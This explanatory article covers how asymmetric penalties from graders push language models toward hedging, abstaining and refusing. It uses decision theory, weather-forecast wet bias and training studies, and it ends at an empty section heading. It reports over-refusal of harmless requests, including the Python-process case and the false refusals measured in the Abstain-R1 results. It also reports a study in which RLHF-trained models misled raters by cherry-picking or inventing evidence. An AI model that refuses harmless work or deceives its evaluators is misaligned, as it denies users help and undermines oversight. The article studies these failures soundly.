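# How asymmetric penalties from graders produce systematically hedged model outputs

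## Graders, penalties and the kinds of hedged output

Hedging under asymmetric penalties is a proposed explanation for why language models sometimes qualify, withhold or refuse answers more than their knowledge warrants. Developers train these models partly on scores from a grader, which can be a person, another model or a program. Penalties are asymmetric when the grader deducts more for one kind of mistake than for the opposite kind. A model that maximizes its score should then drift toward the mistake with the smaller penalty. The penalty ratio is the penalty for one type of error divided by the penalty for the opposite type. If a grader deducts three points for a confident falsehood and one point for a needless "I don't know", the ratio is 3.

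### How models learn from scores

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of writing. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the unfinished prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gave the right name and then continued with text about senators, gambling legislation and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms and then stopped.

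Much of that further training relies on scores. The classic recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the form OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on example answers, about 10,000 in the early recipe, to teach it the question-and-answer format. Human raters then see a prompt with two or more candidate outputs and mark which is better, often on a scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other.

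These judgments are relative. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the chosen output need not be correct, only preferred to the alternatives shown, all of which may be wrong. Training often discards the strength of the preference too. Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale, but training reduced each answer to a binary signal. Meta kept more of this information in Llama 2 by adding a term for the gap between ratings. With a binary signal, a rater who minds a confident error far more than a vague answer can express this only through which output they choose in each pair.

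A reward model learns to predict those choices. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a given prompt and output. The standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two such numbers into the probability that a rater would prefer output A to output B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

An output has a predicted 50% chance of winning against one with an equal score, 73% if it leads by 1 and 88% if it leads by 2. Training adjusts the reward model so that the outputs raters chose receive high probabilities of winning. These probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged. The reward for "I don't know" therefore depends on how it and similar outputs fared against the other outputs raters saw.

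Reinforcement learning comes last. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns probabilities to possible outputs. It generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

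Because the reward model only approximates what people want, unrestrained maximization can end in repeated text, or in readable mathematical reasoning with absurd answers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over outputs sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's. Suppose the starting model hedges on 20% of questions and the policy on 60%, and ignore all other differences. The divergence is then 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38. With β at 0.1, the penalty for this shift is 0.038 units of reward, so the shift is worthwhile only if hedging raises the average reward by more than that. A larger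 β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, including whatever habits that model had.

### Programs and models as graders

Human raters now do only part of the grading. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for instance by testing whether a mathematical answer is right, and the result is the reward. Lambert and colleagues coined the name in 2024 for their work on Tülu 3, and DeepSeek made the method famous with its reasoning model R1.

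Other language models also act as graders. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model picks the better of two outputs according to a principle from a written list, and its picks train the policy much as human choices would. More recently, developers have turned to rubrics, lists of criteria for a particular prompt that a judging model applies one by one. A rubric can state an asymmetric penalty explicitly. Lambert reproduces a template for science questions that gives desirable items a weight from 1 to 5 and pitfalls a weight of −1 or −2. An answer can lose five points for omitting an essential fact but at most two for falling into a listed pitfall. Other things equal, training on such a rubric would favor including a doubtful claim.

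Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while data from AI graders is biased but has little noise. A lopsided penalty is a systematic bias, so an AI grader that has one would probably apply it more consistently than a group of human raters would.

### Hedge, abstention, refusal and over-refusal

Suppose a user asks what year a bridge opened. A model that answers "probably some time in the late nineteenth century, though accounts differ" is hedging, which means giving an answer so vague or qualified that it commits to little. A model that answers "I don't know when it opened" is abstaining, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Either response can be reasonable when the evidence is weak.

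A refusal declines a request as harmful or improper. Most people would want some refusals, such as "I can't help you break into a house." Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, as when a user asks how to shoot a portrait at dusk and the model answers, "I can't assist with shooting people." In a real case from 2023, a user asked Anthropic's Claude 2.1 how to kill all Python processes on a server, which means stopping some running programs. The model apologized and said it should not give recommendations about harming processes. Lambert reports that such refusals have become less prominent as the industry has settled on a narrower set of harms.

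A single rate of "cautious outputs" would combine different kinds of hedging. Suppose two models each decline 30 prompts in 100. One abstains on 25 obscure factual questions and refuses 5 requests, while the other abstains on 5 and refuses 25. The first may just be admitting that it doesn't know obscure facts, while the second may be useless to a chemistry student. Abstaining avoids the penalty for a false answer, and refusing avoids the penalty for harmful help. A developer may well grade the two with different graders, one that encourages caution and one that discourages it.

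Hedges need a separate count because a grader may mark one as correct. If the question is when a bridge opened and the answer is 1887, "late nineteenth century" is true, so it can earn credit where an abstention earns none. Over-refusals can't be counted from the outputs alone, because someone has to judge whether each request was harmless.

Refusals in a finished product may also come from outside the policy. Lambert attributes the Python case partly to deployment settings such as the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. Many chat applications also run separate safety filters that intercept a request before it reaches the main model, so a count of refusals in such a product measures more than the effect of training.

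### Calibration

Predictions are calibrated when their probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, cognitive psychologist Susan Joslyn explained in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) that a 20% chance of rain tomorrow means rain will fall on 20% of days with the same atmospheric conditions. Many people think it means rain will fall over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time.

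If a language model gives each of 100 answers a 70% chance of being right, and 70 are right, the model is calibrated at that level. If 50 are right, it is overconfident, and if 85 are right, it is underconfident. Both are miscalibration. The model may state these probabilities in words, or researchers may compute internal ones from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, and the two can disagree.

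A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) distinguish calibration from sharpness, the degree to which forecasts approach 0 or 100%. Rain fell about 21% of the time in their data, so a forecaster who announced a 21% chance every day would have been well calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Similarly, if a model gave every answer a 60% chance of being right, and 60% of them were, its estimates would be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone identify the wrong answers.

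Calibration alone does not determine what a model should do. A person who correctly puts the chance of rain at 5% may still carry an umbrella, because getting soaked is much worse than carrying one. Similarly, a model with accurate probabilities can score best by abstaining on a question it would probably get right, if the grader penalizes mistakes heavily enough.

### The wet bias of weather forecasters

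Some commercial forecasters overstate small chances of rain, a habit called wet bias. *Accuracy versus perceived accuracy* (Cook, 2012) relays the explanation in Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* that people notice a failure to predict rain more than a false alarm. The public blames the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic, but unexpected sun does no such harm. The audience is the grader here and its anger is the penalty, so a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5% has a motive to announce 20%.

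Bickel and Kim compared 169,163 forecasts from The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster and website, with the actual weather at 42 locations in the United States between November 2004 and January 2006. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. These made up 4,930 of the 17,338 same-day forecasts. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were reliable, so the distortion was mainly at the low end, as would be expected if forecasters overstated small chances of rain to avoid angering picnickers.

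Bickel and Kim, however, suggest that the bias came from the channel's forecasting procedure. Forecasters changed a verbal description, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then made the smallest change to the underlying probabilities that would fit the new words. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, so the software appears to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same. The bias could therefore have arisen without anyone shading a forecast to please viewers. The evidence for a deliberate bias is testimony from Bruce Rose, the Weather Channel meteorologist who explained the company's procedures to Bickel and Kim. He told Silver that the company would be in trouble if its rain forecasts had no bias. The 5.5% figure fits either cause, and both may have contributed.

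The bias was also smaller in later data. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts that three providers made between 2008 and 2010. In the warm half of the year, the Weather Channel's next-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by an average of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 6.4 in the earlier study, though the two studies covered different places. Regional tables from the newer data, *TWC West* and *TWC East North Central*, show rain after 16% and 14% of the channel's 20% forecasts. These figures combine forecasts made one to nine days ahead, so they are not directly comparable with the same-day 5.5%.

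Forecasts from the National Weather Service, the government's forecaster, erred the other way, which complicates their use as a control. Its three-day forecasts for the warm season gave an average chance of rain of 15.8%, but rain fell 21.9% of the time. Part of that gap may come from the method, because the service seldom displayed chances below 20% and Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as zero.

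They also found that The Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasts of 50% because it believed users would take one as an admission of ignorance. Where rain falls on about 22% of days, a 50% forecast is a strong statement, since it is more than double the usual chance. Cook describes a cruder practice, in which forecasters flip a coin to move the 50 to 60 or 40. The same public can therefore penalize both missed rain and the appearance of doubt, and the second penalty pushes forecasters to sound surer than they are. Graders of language models can likewise push models to sound too sure by penalizing apparent doubt.

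A forecaster who announces a 20% chance of rain on days when it rains 5% of the time may believe the 20%, or may believe 5% and raise the number to avoid complaints. Similarly, a language model that hedges, abstains or refuses too much may have poor estimates of its chances of being right, or it may have good estimates and be responding to an asymmetric penalty.

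## What decision theory predicts under unequal penalties

Suppose a model knows exactly how likely it is to be right and always gives the output with the highest expected score, which is the average across everything that could be true, weighted by probability. Decision theory then determines what the model should output under any set of penalties. Real models don't fully meet either condition, but the calculation shows how much hedging, abstention and refusal the penalties alone would produce. Writers on decision theory usually call the penalty ratio a cost ratio.

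### Numerical forecasts

Economists have studied this problem for numerical forecasts. Suppose a garage tells customers how many days a repair will take. The actual time, y, averages μ days, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of σ days. The garage promises f days, and its error is e = y − f, which is positive when the repair takes longer than promised.

A simple asymmetric penalty charges a fixed rate per day on each side. Economists call it lin-lin loss because it is linear in both directions:

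loss = α × e if e is positive, and (1 − α) × |e| if e is negative.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the penalty ratio is α/(1 − α). If a day of unexpected delay loses the garage three times as much goodwill as a day of needless padding, α is 0.75.

To find the best promise, imagine lengthening it by a tiny amount, d. If the repair overruns the promise, the change saves α × d. If the repair finishes early, the change costs (1 − α) × d. Write F(f) for the probability that the repair takes no longer than f days. Lengthening the promise pays as long as

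α × (1 − F(f)) > (1 − α) × F(f),

which simplifies to F(f) < α. The garage should therefore stop where F(f) = α, a point that statisticians call the α-quantile. With α at 0.75, that is the number of days within which the garage has a 75% chance of finishing.

If repair times follow a normal distribution, the α-quantile is μ + σΦ⁻¹(α), where μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ⁻¹(α) is the number of standard deviations above the average needed to cover a share α of repairs. For α = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(α) is 0.674. If a repair takes 10 days on average, the best promise is 11.3 days when the standard deviation is 2 days, 12.7 days when it is 4, and 10 days when the garage knows the repair time exactly.

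Under lin-lin loss, the tenth day of delay costs no more than the first. Linex loss, short for linear-exponential, punishes long delays more severely:

loss = exp(ae) − ae − 1.

When a is positive, the penalty grows almost exponentially with delay but only about linearly with earliness, so the ratio between the two depends on the size of the error. At a = 0.5, the penalty for finishing one day late is 1.4 times the penalty for finishing one day early. At four days, the ratio is 3.9.

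Substituting y − f for e gives the expected loss:

exp(−af) × E[exp(ay)] − a(μ − f) − 1,

where E[ ] means the average over possible repair times. A longer promise shrinks the first term and increases the rest. The two effects balance, and the derivative with respect to f is zero, when exp(af) = E[exp(ay)]. For a normal distribution the right-hand side equals exp(aμ + a²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by a gives the best promise, f = μ + aσ²/2. With a = 0.5, the garage should add one day when σ is 2 and four days when σ is 4. Doubling the uncertainty doubles the padding under lin-lin loss and quadruples it under linex loss.

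Clive Granger worked out the lin-lin case in 1969, in a paper reprinted as *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (Granger, 2001). Hal Varian introduced linex loss in 1975 for assessing real estate. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, used it to criticize the many economic studies that took biased forecasts as evidence that forecasters were irrational. A forecaster who minimizes expected linex loss is rational but will still be wrong on average in a predictable direction. (Zellner subtracts the outcome from the forecast, so the bias there is −aσ²/2.) Other textbook signs of a good forecast can also fail. Patton and Timmermann, in *Properties of Optimal Forecasts*, showed that even the best forecasts can have errors that correlate over time.

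Granger suggested adding a constant to the usual forecast. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, showed that the best amount to add changes with the uncertainty, and that adding a constant amount can be worse than adding nothing. Suppose σ is usually 4 days, so under the linex loss above the garage pads every promise by four days. On a routine job with a σ of 1 day, the best padding is six hours, and the habitual four days produces almost nine times the expected loss of no padding. A language model that attached the same caveat to every answer would similarly hedge too much when its uncertainty was low.

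The gain from leaning toward the less penalized error may also be small. By Christoffersen and Diebold's formulas, the best forecast under lin-lin loss has a 20% lower expected loss than the unbiased one when one error is penalized three times as heavily as the other, but only a 3% lower one when it is penalized 1.5 times as heavily.

In *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, Cain and Janssen (1995) asked a real estate agent about the costs of misjudging a selling price and found that overestimates cost about 1.5 times as much as underestimates. The prices of 133 houses varied around their statistical model's predictions with a standard deviation of about $8,500. Together with the cost ratio, this implies that the agent should quote about $2,100 below the expected price. Cain and Janssen also fitted linex loss to the agent's answers, which implies a reduction of only about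 $770. Linex loss treats small errors almost evenly, so it gives less reason to bias an estimate when most errors are small. The shape of the penalty can therefore matter as much as the ratio for numerical estimates.

### Answering or abstaining

Many questions have answers that are simply right or wrong. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts λ points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

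p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining scores 0. A model with probability p of being right then does better on average by answering when p is above the answer threshold, λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, the model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. If it has a 70% chance on each of 100 questions, answering them all would earn about 70 points and lose about 90, so it should abstain on every one. It would then give up about 70 right answers to avoid about 30 wrong ones.

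The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's work on machines that recognize patterns, such as printed characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for declining to classify a pattern, or "rejecting" it, and how making fewer errors requires more rejections. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the version with λ for language models in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

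A grader may also penalize abstention. If abstaining loses k points, answering is better when (1 + λ)p − λ > −k, so the threshold falls to (λ − k)/(1 + λ). With λ = 3 and k = 1, it is 50%. Once k reaches 3, abstaining loses as many points as a wrong answer, and the model should always guess. Partial credit of 0.2 points for abstaining (k = −0.2) raises the threshold from 75% to 80%.

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the best decisions, just as it makes no difference in a reward model. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change them either. Adding 3 to each score in the example gives 4 points for a right answer, 3 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This grader never deducts points, but the threshold is still 75%. A reward model can therefore penalize errors heavily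 without giving any output a negative score.

The derivation assumes p is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying satellite and other remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of image. A language model that was overconfident about biographies and underconfident about arithmetic might likewise do better with a higher threshold for biographies than for arithmetic.

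### Complying or refusing

A model that receives a possibly harmful request faces a similar choice. Let q be the probability that the request is harmful, C_h the cost of complying with a harmful request and C_r the cost of refusing a harmless one. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of complying is q × C_h, and the expected cost of refusing is (1 − q) × C_r. Refusing is cheaper when

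q > C_r/(C_r + C_h).

If harmful compliance costs 19 times as much as a needless refusal, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

Suppose 1,000 requests each have a 10% chance of being harmful. Complying with all of them would incur a total penalty of about 1,900 units (100 harmful requests at 19 each), and refusing them all would incur about 900 (900 harmless requests at 1 each). The best policy under these penalties is to refuse all 1,000. About 900 of the refused requests are harmless, even though the model correctly estimated each request's chance of harm at 10%.

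Doctors use an equivalent formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. Replacing B with C_h and H with C_r gives the refusal threshold.

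Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same risk twice, once in the probability and again in the value of the outcome. A grader could make this mistake with a question about toxic chemicals. If few people who ask it mean harm, q is already low. Lowering C_h as well because harm is unlikely would count the same fact twice and lead the model to comply too readily. C_h should measure how bad it is to comply when the request is harmful.

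Doctors' actual thresholds often differ greatly from the ones the formula gives, possibly because people don't consistently maximize expected value. Human raters may not do so either, in which case no single ratio of penalties would describe their judgments.

The penalty for an error can also vary from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank loses the full amount of any fraudulent card payment it approves and earns 2% on a legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, while refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%, but a $50 payment only once it exceeds about 23%. A model could similarly be right to refuse a question about nerve agents and answer one about fireworks, even if both had the same 5% chance of coming from someone with bad intentions.

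### When a hedged answer scores best

A model can also hedge, which puts a third option between answering outright and abstaining. Suppose the grader gives b points for a hedged answer if the underlying answer is right and deducts m points if it is wrong. The hedge earns less credit than an outright answer, so b is below 1, but it also costs less when wrong, so m is below λ. The expected scores are:

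- answering outright: p − λ(1 − p)
- hedging: bp − m(1 − p)
- abstaining: 0

Hedging beats abstaining when bp > m(1 − p), or

p/(1 − p) > m/b.

The left-hand side is the odds of being right, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. Answering outright beats hedging when p − λ(1 − p) > bp − m(1 − p). Collecting the terms gives (1 − b)p > (λ − m)(1 − p), or

p/(1 − p) > (λ − m)/(1 − b).

Hedging is therefore best when the odds lie between m/b and (λ − m)/(1 − b).

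Take λ = 3, b = 0.7 and m = 0.5. The lower limit is odds of 0.71, a probability of about 42%, and the upper limit is odds of 8.33, a probability of about 89%. The expected scores at several probabilities are:

| Chance of being right | Answer outright | Hedge | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.80 | −0.14 | 0 | Abstain |
| 50% | −1.00 | 0.10 | 0 | Hedge |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0 | Hedge |
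| 85% | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0 | Hedge |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 | Answer outright |

Without the option to hedge, the model would answer when its confidence is above 75% and abstain when it is below. With the option, it hedges between 42% and 89%, where it would otherwise have abstained below 75% and answered outright above it. A researcher who counted only abstentions would conclude that the option made the model less cautious, even though the model now qualifies some answers it would have given plainly.

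Hedging wins over some range of confidence levels only if m < bλ, meaning that it must reduce the penalty by a larger proportion than it reduces the credit. In the example, it cuts the penalty by five sixths and the credit by less than a third, so the range is wide. If the grader disliked vagueness and gave only 0.3 points for a correct hedge, hedging would win only between about 63% and 78% confidence. With a credit of 0.1, it would never win, and the model would again answer above 75% and abstain below.

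If the penalty for a wrong outright answer, λ, goes from 3 to 9 and the scores for hedging stay the same, the upper limit rises from 89% to about 97%, but the lower limit stays at 42%. The model hedges more but abstains as often as before. A developer who wanted the model to abstain more often would have to raise the penalty for wrong hedges too, or reward abstention.

The grader may even give credit for a hedge when the model's best guess is wrong, since "late nineteenth century" is true whether a bridge opened in 1887 or 1889. This makes m negative. Because the hedge earns points either way, it beats abstaining at every probability, and a model that maximizes its expected score would never answer "I don't know."

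Doctors face a similar three-way choice. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, found that a doctor should withhold treatment when disease is improbable, treat without further tests when it is probable, and order a test when the probability lies between two thresholds. Unlike a test, which gives the doctor new information, a hedge gives the model none, although it may prompt the user to check.

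### Testable predictions

The formulas for lin-lin forecasts, answers and refusals all use r/(1 + r), where r is the penalty ratio. A model should forecast the r/(1 + r) quantile, answer when its probability of being right exceeds that value, and comply when the probability that a request is harmless exceeds it. The last rule means refusing when the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + r). For answers, r is λ when abstaining scores 0. The table gives the results for several ratios, with the forecast shift toward the error with the smaller penalty, in standard deviations of a normal distribution.

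| Cost ratio | Shift in a forecast | Answer if chance of being right exceeds | Refuse if chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 1.34 | 91% | 9% |
| 19 | 1.64 | 95% | 5% |
| 100 | 2.33 | 99% | 1% |

If penalties cause a model's excess caution, and the model responds to them as decision theory prescribes, several things should follow:

- The lean toward the cheaper error should grow with the cost ratio. The thresholds move quickly at first and then slowly: going from a ratio of 1 to 3 raises the answer threshold by 25 percentage points, and going from 19 to 100 raises it by only 4. The number of outputs that change also depends on how many cases fall between the old threshold and the new one. A model that is nearly always either sure or clueless may hardly change at all.
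- The lean should vanish where the model is certain. A forecaster who knows the outcome has no reason to shade it, and a model with a 100% chance of being right should answer outright however large the penalty for error. If a model hedges about the sum of 2 and 2, the explanation must lie elsewhere, perhaps in a habit of adding caveats to everything.
- The ranking of cases by probability should stay the same. A larger penalty moves the cutoff, but the model should still answer the questions it is most likely to get right and abstain on the ones it is least likely to get right. A model that answered at 60% and abstained at 90% would break this rule. The prediction holds only among cases with equal stakes, since Elkan's bank should refuse a $1,000 payment with a 5% chance of fraud and approve a $50 payment with a 20% chance.
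- Where hedging is an option, a larger penalty for wrong outright answers should produce more hedges and no more abstentions, unless the scores for hedging or abstaining change too.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A grader can also ask the model to state its probability of being right and then score that probability. Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020), in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, give the usual definitions of proper and strictly proper scoring rules. A rule is proper if stating the true probability maximizes the expected score, and strictly proper if no other stated probability does.

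The Brier score is a standard example. If the model reports a probability c, it receives 1 − (1 − c)² when its answer is right and 1 − c² when its answer is wrong. With a true probability p, the expected score is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on the reported confidence c, and it is smallest when c = p. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.76 if it reports 60%, and 0.72 if it reports either 40% or 80%.

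The +1, −λ, 0 rule can score stated probabilities if the grader counts any report below the threshold as an abstention. The rule is then proper but not strictly proper. With λ = 3, a model with an 80% chance of being right gets the same expected score whether it reports 80% or 99%, since both count as answering. Understating or overstating its confidence never raises its expected score, and lowers it only if the report crosses 75%.

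Other scoring rules reward dishonest reports of confidence. Suppose a model reports confidence c, and the grader deducts the absolute difference between c and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected loss is 0.6(1 − c) + 0.4c, or 0.6 − 0.2c. This loss is smallest when c = 1, so the model does best by reporting 100% confidence.

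Linex loss can push small probabilities upward. If rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, the condition exp(af) = E[exp(ay)] still gives the best forecast. With a = 2.75, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 5% should announce 20%, which resembles the wet bias of The Weather Channel. But the same forecaster should turn a 50% chance into a 77% forecast, and the channel's same-day forecasts in that range were reliable, so this loss would explain only part of the pattern.

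A penalty can be asymmetric without distorting the report. Iacopini and colleagues describe a method by Robert Winkler for building such scores from symmetric ones. The method measures the Brier score relative to a chosen baseline and divides the result by one number for reports above the baseline and by another for reports below it. With a baseline of 20%, the divisors are 0.64 above and 0.04 below. If the true probability is 20%, a report of 10% lowers the expected score by 0.25, and a report of 30% lowers it by only 0.016. The penalty for understating by ten points is 16 times the penalty for overstating by ten, but 20% is still the best report.

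Under lin-lin loss, a small move away from the average toward the less penalized error reduces the expected loss. Under Winkler's score, however, any move away from the true probability lowers the expected score, even if moves in one direction lower it more than moves in the other. An asymmetric penalty on stated probabilities therefore need not give a model any reason to misstate them.

A developer can use a strictly proper score to separate the model's confidence estimate from the decision to answer. In Che and colleagues' method, the model answers every question during training and states its confidence, which is scored with the Brier score. Once the model is in use, the system withholds any answer whose stated confidence is at or below λ/(1 + λ). A perfectly rational model would abstain on the same questions if it were trained on a rule that gives +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong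 one and 0 for abstaining. But Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, gradient training on that rule drives a model toward abstaining on everything.

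## How a grader's penalty becomes a trained habit

A developer who grades with a program can simply type in a penalty. When people grade by choosing between two outputs, nobody sets the penalty, and its size depends on how often raters reject each kind of error. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula shows how:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability that a rater prefers A. The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds of being preferred. If 95% of raters prefer "I don't know" to a false answer, the difference is ln 19, or 2.94. It is 2.94 whether the false answer gives the wrong year for a bridge or a fatal dose of a drug. The amount of harm matters only if it makes raters agree more.

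A wide gap in reward therefore indicates agreement. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 compared 512 pairs of outputs 12 times each. It reached the same verdict all 12 times for more than half of the pairs in the top fifth by reward gap, but for fewer than 40% in the bottom fifth. Most preference datasets record only one choice per pair, while estimating P to within ten percentage points can take up to 97 choices. A reward model has to make up for the missing choices by pooling similar pairs, so it has little data on unusual errors.

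### Errors that raters notice

Raters can't punish an error they miss. Suppose raters prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 90% of the time, a reward gap of ln 9, or 2.20. A rater who misses an error treats the false answer as right, and so prefers "I don't know" only 10% of the time. A rater who notices it prefers "I don't know" 95% of the time. If a share n of raters notice, "I don't know" beats the false answer with probability

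0.95n + 0.10(1 − n).

The log-odds of this probability give the reward lost by answering incorrectly. Dividing that loss by 2.20, the reward gained by answering correctly, gives the penalty ratio λ. The answer threshold is λ/(1 + λ), as before.

| Raters who notice the error | "I don't know" preferred to false answer | Reward lost by a false answer | λ | Answer if chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
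| 40% | 44% | −0.24 | below 0 | 0% (always answer) |
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 4% |
| 70% | 69.5% | 0.82 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 1.86 | 0.85 | 46% |
| 100% | 95% | 2.94 | 1.34 | 57% |

Raters who hate false answers but catch only half of them train the model to guess. Even if they caught every false answer, the threshold would be just 57%. Of every 730 raters, 729 would have to prefer "I don't know" to the false answer to produce a λ of 3. The table also assumes that the reward model can distinguish false answers from true ones. Where it can't, it scores both the same, and the penalty disappears however careful the raters were.

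Training can also make errors harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models far weaker than today's. They trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, then gave raters three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. RLHF raised the share of outputs that raters approved by 6.0 percentage points with a reward model built for the task and by 9.4 points with a general one, but correctness barely changed in either case.

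In a programming version, raters had ten minutes and could run the code. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness.

The raters became worse at catching errors after RLHF. With the task-specific reward model, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. The rise was similar with the general reward model, and the rate for wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained model cherry-picked evidence from the passage or invented it, and its programs were harder to read. If raters in the worked example noticed errors at the task-specific rates, 59% before and 35% after, the answer threshold would fall from 16% to zero. But the models in the experiment always had to give an answer,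 so it did not test whether abstention declined.

### Changing one number in the reward

It is hard to isolate the effect of a penalty by comparing finished models, because they differ in too many other ways. A cleaner test is to train the same model several times and change one number in the reward. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) did this in *Abstain-R1* with Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model. They first fine-tuned it on about 4,600 examples, including abstentions that explained what information was missing. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on a mix of questions, about 30% of which had no determinable answer.

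Liang and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer to an answerable question and 0 for a wrong one. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earned 0.3 points, and correctly identifying the problem earned another 0.7. Correct formatting earned a further point, which doesn't affect the comparison if the model always earns it. They tested penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1 for abstaining on an answerable question.

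The expected scores show what should happen. Let u be the chance that a question is unanswerable, p the chance of answering correctly if it is answerable, and k the penalty. Abstaining with a correct explanation scores u − (1 − u)k on average, and answering scores (1 − u)p. Abstaining is better when

u/(1 − u) > p + k.

With p at 50%, the model should abstain once u exceeds 33% if there is no penalty, 50% if the penalty is 0.5, and 60% if it is 1. Abstentions should therefore fall as the penalty rises, and the first increase should reduce them more than the second.

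The results on a test of about 2,900 questions were:

| Training | Right answers, answerable questions | Needless abstentions, answerable questions | Abstentions, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Penalty of 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

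Without a penalty, reinforcement learning doubled the rate of needless abstentions, which Liang and colleagues call false refusals, and lowered the model's accuracy by nine points relative to fine-tuning alone. A penalty of 0.5 prevented most of this damage, and raising it to 1 made little further difference. Since the rest of the training was the same, this is good evidence that the grader's penalty setting caused the excess abstention.

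The last column fits less well, because the abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 63.9% to 68.1% when the penalty went from 0.5 to 1. A model that had only become more reluctant to abstain would have abstained less on those questions too. The stronger penalty may have helped the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. With one figure for each setting, the rise could also be chance variation between training runs.

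The mix of training questions mattered as much as the penalty. When Liang and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions from training, abstaining was never rewarded, and the model abstained on only 0.5% of answerable questions and 4.4% of unanswerable ones.

### Hedges that escape the grader

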